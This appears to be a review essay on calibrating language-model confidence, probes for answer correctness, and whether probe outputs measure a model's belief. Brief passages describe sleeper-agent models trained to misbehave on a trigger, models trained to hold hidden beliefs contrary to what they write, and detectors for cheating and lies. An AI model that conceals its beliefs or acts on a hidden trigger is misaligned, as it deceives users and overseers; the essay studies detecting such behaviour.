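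A researcher could estimate how likely the label is to apply by collecting tokens with activations between 7 and 9 and having people check them. If 70 of 100 are plural nouns, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate for tokens from that source with activations in that band. The share of plural nouns does not necessarily rise with the activation. If "bus" and "gas" activate the latent more strongly than "dogs", the share will be lower in the top band than in the one below. The tokens must also come from ordinary text, because many label tests favour strongly activating examples, and their samples would contain far more plural nouns than the text the model processes in use.

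### Calibration and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a classifier that outputs a class $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, where $Y$ is the true class:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. For a single event such as "this word is a plural noun", let $p$ be the predicted probability, with $y=1$ if the event happens and $y=0$ if not. The condition is then $\mathbb{P}(y=1 \mid p) = p$. Both conditions refer to a particular distribution of cases.

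Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from this ideal. One sorts the $n$ cases into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin, $\bar{p}_b$, with the share of cases in which the event happened, $\bar{y}_b$. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. With $n_b$ for the number of cases in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

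AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(s^+ = s^-)$$

Ten cases show the difference. A classifier gives five words a logit of 2.77 for "plural noun" (a sigmoid output of 0.94), and four of them are plural nouns. It gives another five words a logit of −0.81 (a sigmoid output of 0.31), and two of those are plural nouns. The table compares these sigmoid outputs with three alternatives.

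| Scores | First five words | Last five words | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid outputs | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Logits halved before the sigmoid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid outputs divided by 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 for every word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The six plural nouns and four other words form 24 pairs. The plural noun has the higher score in 12 pairs, 10 are ties and 2 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Halving the logits and dividing the outputs by 10 are strictly increasing transformations, so they cannot change the order of the words. AUROC therefore stays the same, while the calibration error ranges from 0 to 0.54.

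The last row is perfectly calibrated on these words, since six of the ten are plural nouns, but it gives every word the same probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It penalises failure to distinguish between words as well as poor calibration, so a lower score does not always mean better calibration. The first row, for example, has a lower score than the last but is worse calibrated.

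ECE depends on the choice of bins. With one bin for all ten words, the sigmoid outputs average 0.62, the share of plural nouns is 0.6, and the ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.02, because an excess in one group cancels a shortfall in the other. Ten words are also too few to show that a classifier is overconfident. If 0.94 were the true probability for each of the first five words, at least one of them would still fail to be a plural noun 26% of the time.

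### Temperature and Platt scaling

Halving the logits in the example is a case of temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no questions, multiplies the logit by $a$ and adds $b$:

$$\hat{q}_{\text{temp}} = \max_k\, \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)_k \qquad \hat{q}_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the outputs less extreme. With two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. To choose the parameters, researchers keep the network fixed and minimise the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the right answer, on labelled data held out from training. A large network may get almost all of its training data right, so fitting the parameters on that data would make very high confidence look justified. Checking the result requires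 a third set of data.

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling after finding that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network's outputs more extreme. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of parameters, overfitted the small held-out set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

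Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest output for an input, so accuracy stays the same. But with three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At $T = 1$, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of (1.2, 0, −10) give 0.77. At $T = 2$, these become 0.58 and 0.64. AUROC is therefore certain to stay the same only if the same increasing function is applied to every input's final score.

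The method assumes that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. Suppose a team calibrates a cheating detector on sessions of which 20% involve cheating and then uses it where only 1% do. If nothing else has changed, every logit is now too high by

$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.2$$

and subtracting 3.2 from $b$ restores the calibration. If the model has started to cheat in a new way, no such formula is available, and the team has to label new sessions. The parameters also belong to one event. Those for "this word is a plural noun" say nothing about how likely the model is to write a plural noun next, even if both predictions use the same unit.

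### Three quantities called "confidence"

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) divides research on language models' confidence into work on token probabilities, on consistency across repeated answers, and on the confidence a model states in words. Suppose a model is asked ten times, "What is the capital of Australia?" It answers "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" twice and "Sydney" three times, and when asked how sure it is of Canberra, it says 95%. If these samples are representative, the probability of the exact answer "Canberra" is about 0.5, the model's consistency in naming Canberra is 0.7, and its verbalized confidence is 0.95. Each of these three numbers is called the model's confidence in some papers.

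Researchers may score an answer of several tokens by multiplying the token probabilities, which gives the probability that the model writes that sequence. They may instead take the geometric mean, which is not the sequence's probability but keeps long answers from automatically scoring lower. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.24 and the geometric mean is 0.62.

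Some measures combine token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a "token probability" estimate based on the probabilities of the digits the model could write when stating its confidence, not those of the words in its answer. Its "self-consistency" estimate takes the most common answer and averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave it. If three of four samples agree and each states 0.9, the estimate is 0.9, although the proportion of samples that agree is 0.75.

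Even the token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, varied the prompt, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table gives averages over five open models and four sets of questions.

| Score for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
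|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Whether token probability or verbalized confidence ranks answers better depends on the prompt. The two token scores have the same average ECE, but those after the bare question averaged 0.15 and were mostly too low, while those after the other prompt averaged 0.73 and were too high. A correction fitted to one would make the other worse. Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence in a correct answer rose by 0.11 on average when they replaced one accepted spelling or name with the form the dataset treats as standard. Rewording an answer without changing whether it is true can therefore change the model's stated probability that it is true.

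### How well current language models are calibrated

Calibration is best documented for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

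They explain this by the training loss. A model that put 70% of its probability on one meaning but was right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by shifting some probability elsewhere. Pretraining should therefore remove the error, as long as the model can predict its likely answer in advance. Reasoning step by step breaks that condition because the model often cannot predict which answer the reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest majority of their answers or less.

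Models trained further after pretraining were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration was still fairly good after fine-tuning on example responses, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Training on preferences between responses made it much worse. Most people use models that have had further training, so they can take little reassurance from good calibration in base models.

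Verbalized confidence varies widely between current models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

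The paper reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated, so the gap between its score of 0.1875 and 0.103 reflects knowledge of the answers as well as calibration. The result for Flash-Lite is better supported. It mostly gave confidence levels of either about 25% or more than 80%, and it was badly overconfident on spatial questions and on recalling specific words from books.

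A model's stated confidence is of little use to its users if it is nearly the same for every answer. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90–100% for almost all its answers. On clean inputs, the 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs. Asking for a model's confidence after it answers, instead of before, can help. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) found that this change reduced the ECE of two proprietary models on mathematics from 0.29 to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.77. Kale also writes the sigmoid output of a probe as $p(z=1 \mid \mathbf{h})$, the probability of a correct answer given the activations, but that notation does not make the output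 calibrated.

The clearest recent case of good ranking with poor calibration comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its probability of resolving each, which had to be at least 50%. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, they compared the forecasts for the other 87 with the results.

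| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17.

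The task may have encouraged high numbers because the model had to find 100 problems above 50%. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were only nine successes, some from related problems with similar proofs. The overconfidence is much too large for either point to explain, but this result doesn't show that an 80% from the same model should be read as 37% on trivia questions.

Users can rarely look up calibration figures for the model they are using. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, although the GPT-4 report had included some. They argue that most benchmarks could add a calibration score immediately, because it requires only a confidence value and a judgement of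 correctness for each answer. Long free-form answers are harder to score, since one response can contain both true and false claims.

### Wording for published results

A paper that reports a probability or a confidence should state the quantity, the event, the data, and either the calibration step or the lack of one. The examples below use invented figures.

| Claims too much | Says what the researcher measured |
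|---|---|
| The latent is 80% sure that this is a plural noun. | The latent's activation was 8. Its maximum on 10 million tokens of web text was 10. |
| The probability of a plural noun is 0.94. | The classifier's sigmoid output for "plural noun" was 0.94. We did not calibrate it. |
| The calibrated probability is 0.80. | After temperature scaling on 2,000 held-out words from news articles, the estimated probability that this word is a plural noun was 0.80. On 2,000 further words from the same source, the ECE was 0.02 with 10 equal bins. |
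| The model's confidence was 0.9. | Asked after answering, the model stated a 90% chance that its answer was correct. On this benchmark, 71% of the answers to which it gave 90% were correct. |

For token probabilities, Kim and Kang also recommend reporting the full prompt, the method of combining them across tokens, the rule for marking an answer correct, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside the ECE. The prompt matters most, because a threshold chosen under one prompt may flag a very different share of answers under another.

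Many uses of a unit do not require a probability. A team that can review 50 coding sessions a day needs a score that ranks sessions with cheating near the top, and "score" is an accurate name for it. The team needs calibrated probabilities when it has to estimate how many sessions involve cheating, or decide whether an alarm is likely enough to be right to justify stopping a model.

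## When a probe's output can be called the model's confidence or belief

With enough labelled answers, a team can train a probe to output a calibrated probability that a language model's answer is correct. Suppose the probe outputs 0.8 for an answer, while the model wrote that it was 95% confident. The probe's calibration supports only the claim that about 80% of answers with that score are correct. Saying that the model is really only 80% confident would require further evidence about the model's own state.

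### How a probe can find something the network does not use

To train a linear probe, researchers run the network on labelled inputs and save the activation vector $h$ from one layer. They fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 for positive cases and close to 0 for negative ones. The network stays fixed. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. However, as Barez and colleagues explain, this information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with the label. A probe for parts of speech, for example, might rely on how common a word is.

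A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising the label for each word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label. For example, a coin toss might decide whether "dogs" is labelled A or B wherever it occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe for plural nouns gets 95% right and the same kind of probe gets 90% right on the coin tosses, the selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and the 95% is little evidence of how the network represents plurals.

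Selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the information. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The probe now gives the same output for every input, and the researchers check whether the network's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the network probably relied on what they removed, although the removal may have damaged other information too. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, as it is when ablating a single unit.

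A probe can be useful without passing any causal test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that developers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers built a direction from a few generic pairs, such as answering yes or no when asked about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers attributed this to the two groups lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

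### Probes that are better calibrated than the model's statements

Several studies from 2026 compare probes for correctness with the confidence models state. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each forecast would turn out to be correct. They tried all 36 layers, several positions in the text and three ways of combining activations across tokens, then chose a layer 21 probe that measures how pairs of learned projections vary together over the text. They also trained probes for two general-purpose models. The table gives results on held-out questions.

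| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the forecaster's 3,020 test forecasts, the probe and the stated probability ranked answers almost equally well. They differed in calibration, mainly because the model overstated its high probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were correct 44% of the time.

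The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to outcomes but did not recalibrate the stated probabilities. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 might close much of the gap. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a model trained to be calibrated. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, though the probe still ranked answers better than any alternative they tried.

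*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a probe can add something a conversion table cannot. The researchers trained a linear probe on two reasoning models, using activations from just after the model finishes reasoning and just before it answers. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than the stated confidence's. For the larger model, Qwen3-14B, recalibrating the stated confidence made it as good as the probe on TriviaQA (an ECE of 0.013, against 0.015 for the probe). On the other three sets, the recalibrated stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe.

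On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its outputs no longer matched the share of correct answers. It was also poor at ranking different answers to the same question (AUROC about 0.65), so it mostly detected which questions the model could answer. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average output was still 0.67.

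### Steering the confidence a model states

A model's stated confidence can be poor even when its activations predict its accuracy well. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) suggests that this is because information about accuracy and stated confidence lies along different directions in the activations. In three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one probe predicted how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

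They then built a steering vector from the difference between activations when the model stated more than 75% confidence and when it stated less than 25% on the same question. Adding this vector to Llama 3.1 8B raised its average stated confidence on TriviaQA questions from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. In these tests, the model only rated its confidence and did not answer the questions. This is good evidence that the direction affects the confidence the model states.

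Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular probes can have identical outputs, as when one reads only the first coordinate of $h$, the other reads only the second, and the two coordinates are always equal. When Miao and Ungar instead compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this change "reasoning contamination".

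Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express it. Their best demonstration is a procedure that reads the accuracy probe and steers the model's stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. But the researchers supplied the connection between the probe's output and the stated confidence, so the improvement shows that the information was available to them but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

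### From "80% of these answers are correct" to "the model is 80% confident"

A probe's output can be well calibrated without measuring the model's confidence. In the forecasting study, the forecaster was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the right answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe that detected only whether the articles mentioned the answer, and output 0.9 if they did and 0.3 if they didn't, would therefore be well calibrated. If the forecaster's overall accuracy were 37%, about what it achieved in the study, the probe's AUROC would be roughly 0.63. But the probe would be measuring a fact about the prompt, and the model might be equally confident in both cases.

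This crude probe and the one at layer 21 could both be calibrated and still give different outputs for the same forecast, say 0.9 and 0.7, but the model can't be both 90% and 70% confident in the same answer. Choosing the probe that extracts the most information from the activations would settle which one predicts best, but its output would still depend on the researchers' choice of questions. Suppose 100 answers have nearly identical activations, and 80 of them are correct. A well-fitted probe will output 0.8 for each. If the researchers discard half of the correct answers and refit the probe, 40 of the remaining 60 are correct, and the output becomes 0.67. The model has not changed, so neither has any confidence it has in those answers. Calibration is therefore a property of the probe, the event and the data together, and the researchers choose the last two.

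Predicting correctness and measuring confidence can be conflicting goals. If a model firmly holds a misconception, an accurate measure of its confidence should be high, but a perfect predictor of correctness would output 0. Training a probe on correctness pushes its output down in these cases whenever the activations allow it. Xi and colleagues treat the average output of 0.67 on consistently wrong answers as a failure. It is a failure if the goal is to catch errors, but it could be an accurate measure of the model's confidence.

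In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, a model's reasoning trace named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's output was 0.665. The researchers replaced 85 with 66 in the text and trained another model on thousands of traces edited this way. That model's stated confidence was much better calibrated, which is useful in practice. But it writes numbers like 66 because the researchers trained it to, so its agreement with the probe is not independent evidence that 0.665 was the first model's confidence.

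### Why lie detectors need more than true and false sentences

Researchers faced the same problem earlier, when they trained probes on true and false statements, hoping to learn what a model believes. If this worked, they could detect lies by comparing what a model believes with what it writes. The post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* summarises a paper in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods. One, by Azaria and Mitchell, used labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount that the probes' accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned which words tend to appear together would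 fail in the same way.

Adding negations to the training data removes only one shortcut. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and most such statements are also easy to verify online and widely believed, so a probe could learn either of those properties instead of truth. A second method, by Burns and others, avoided labels by looking for a direction that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. But a direction that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement would fit that pattern about as well as one that tracks whether the statement is true.

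Role-play allows another shortcut. If only the false answers come from a character such as a conspiracy theorist, a probe can succeed by recognising the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. As with the emotion vectors, even a probe that does respond to belief might be following the character's beliefs instead of the model's own, if the model has any.

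A fair test of a lie detector requires a model that has been shown to believe the opposite of what it writes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to have hidden beliefs, which he verified in their written reasoning and on new tasks. On ordinary models prompted to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

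Sarfati and colleagues use "lie detector" in a looser sense. They removed one article at a time from the prompt and found 460 cases in which the forecaster's stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation. A correctness probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107. The probe may help an auditor notice that an explanation omits an influence, which is not necessarily a lie, but anyone comparing the two stated probabilities would also see the shift.

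### Four conditions for a belief

People usually measure someone's degree of belief by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth that could do the work of a belief. It should meet four conditions, each of which comes in degrees:

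- Accuracy: the values read from the representation are mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know. If they are degrees of belief, they do well under a proper scoring rule.
- Coherence: the values respect logic and probability, stay about the same when someone rewords a statement, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works in every domain. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers fails.
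- Use: the model relies on the representation when it decides what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein include the accuracy condition, even though people can have false beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds, and because an interpreter has to assume that some beliefs are true before identifying others as false. Someone learning an unknown language, for example, assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining before she attributes any strange opinions to them. Similarly, once a method works on questions with settled answers, researchers can use it to look for mistaken beliefs.

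The correctness probes do well on accuracy. Xi and colleagues' probe is also somewhat uniform across sets of factual questions, but its probability scale fails on mathematics, which counts against its uniformity. Coherence is a more serious problem. If one attempt at a question produces "York" and another produces "Glasgow", at most one is right, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than 1. A probe that mainly detects whether the model can answer the question may output 0.7 for both. The models' own statements have the same problem. Xi and colleagues found that the original model's stated confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 2 on a third of questions, and still did on 13% after the model was trained on the probe's outputs.

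In their main experiments, neither Sarfati and colleagues nor Xi and colleagues changed the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model would then behave as if it were more or less sure. Without such evidence that the model uses this direction, "the model's confidence" is a name for the probe's prediction.

### Whether a belief survives other information

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studies statements instead of answers, which makes coherence easier to test. It starts from the philosophical idea that a belief should remain probable when one considers other things one has not ruled out. A model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about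 Paris.

Their probe gives each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. If "true" is highest, they count the statement as a belief, and if "false" is highest, as a disbelief. To estimate the probability of $P$ given another statement $x$, they have the model read "Given $x$, $P$" and apply a second probe. The stability of $P$ is the share of the other statements the model does not disbelieve that leave this estimate above a threshold $t$:

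$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

If nine of ten such statements leave the estimate for "Oslo is in Norway" above the threshold and the tenth, "Oslo is in Sweden", does not, the stability is 0.9.

The researchers applied this to 12 models and three domains. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the conditions that drugs treat. They also challenged the models' beliefs repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar individual probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

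The measured probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make a set of them coherent was small, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 across domains. Coherence here is defined in a three-valued logic, where "Given $x$, $P$" is neither true nor false if $x$ is false. Suppose $P$ has a 0.7 probability of being true, and an unrelated $x$ has a 0.4 probability of being false. The ordinary conditional probability of $P$ given $x$ is still 0.7, but the probability that "Given $x$, $P$" is true is only $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. Doubt about an unrelated statement can therefore make a belief look less stable. Dies and colleagues chose this measure deliberately and also report a version that corrects for this effect.

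The other conditions are harder to assess. Accuracy is partly built in, because the probe is trained on labels for what is actually true. With a perfect probe of this kind, every model would appear to believe all the truths and no falsehoods. Uniformity is doubtful because the threshold for belief differs between models and domains. This threshold is the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe counts as beliefs, and it can be as low as about a third. The conversational challenges are relevant to use because they connect the measure to behaviour. But the researchers did not alter the representation, so a statement's wording or obscurity could explain both its low stability and the model's tendency to change its answer. They acknowledge a similar limitation for their finding that different models tend to have the same unusually stable or fragile beliefs, since they tested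 all the models on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

### The functional reply

Someone could object that these standards are too strict. On functionalist views, a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief, such as tracking the facts and guiding behaviour, whatever the state is made of. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, take this position and conclude, after testing all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, that language models can have beliefs in the sense of minimal functionalism. They report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do. Training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate.

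The moderate coherence of a model's numbers is not a decisive objection to calling them confidence or belief, because people are not fully coherent either. A speaker in the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes this point when an audience member objects that a model's numbers may not behave like real probabilities. The audience also rejects the terms "belief-like representation" and "risk representations", and no experiment could settle some of these complaints. A functionalist can reasonably ask the critics what further evidence they want.

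However, functionalism does not make every predictive probe a measure of belief. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that strange enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so attributing them is useful only given some standard for how beliefs and actions should fit together. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results address that fit. They support saying that a model treats a statement as true, which is a weaker claim than saying that it is 80% confident.

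Under a functional standard, which defines a model's confidence by its role in guiding decisions, a badly calibrated number may qualify better than a calibrated one. Xi and colleagues cite work by Kumaran (2026) in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. By this standard, a stated 95% may be closer to the model's confidence than a calibrated 80% from a probe.

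Researchers could test this by letting a model choose between answering, abstaining and looking something up, with a known penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one and abstaining earns nothing, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above 75%. A model that was 80% confident and maximizing its expected score should answer, but it should abstain if the penalty rose to five points, which raises the threshold to 83%. The researchers could then shift the activations along the probe's direction until the output fell from 0.8 to 0.6, and check whether the model started to abstain at the three-point penalty too. If its choices followed the probe's output across many subjects, a functionalist would have good grounds for calling that output the model's confidence. If they followed the stated number instead, the probe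 would still be useful for predicting errors, but its output should be called "estimated probability that the answer is correct".
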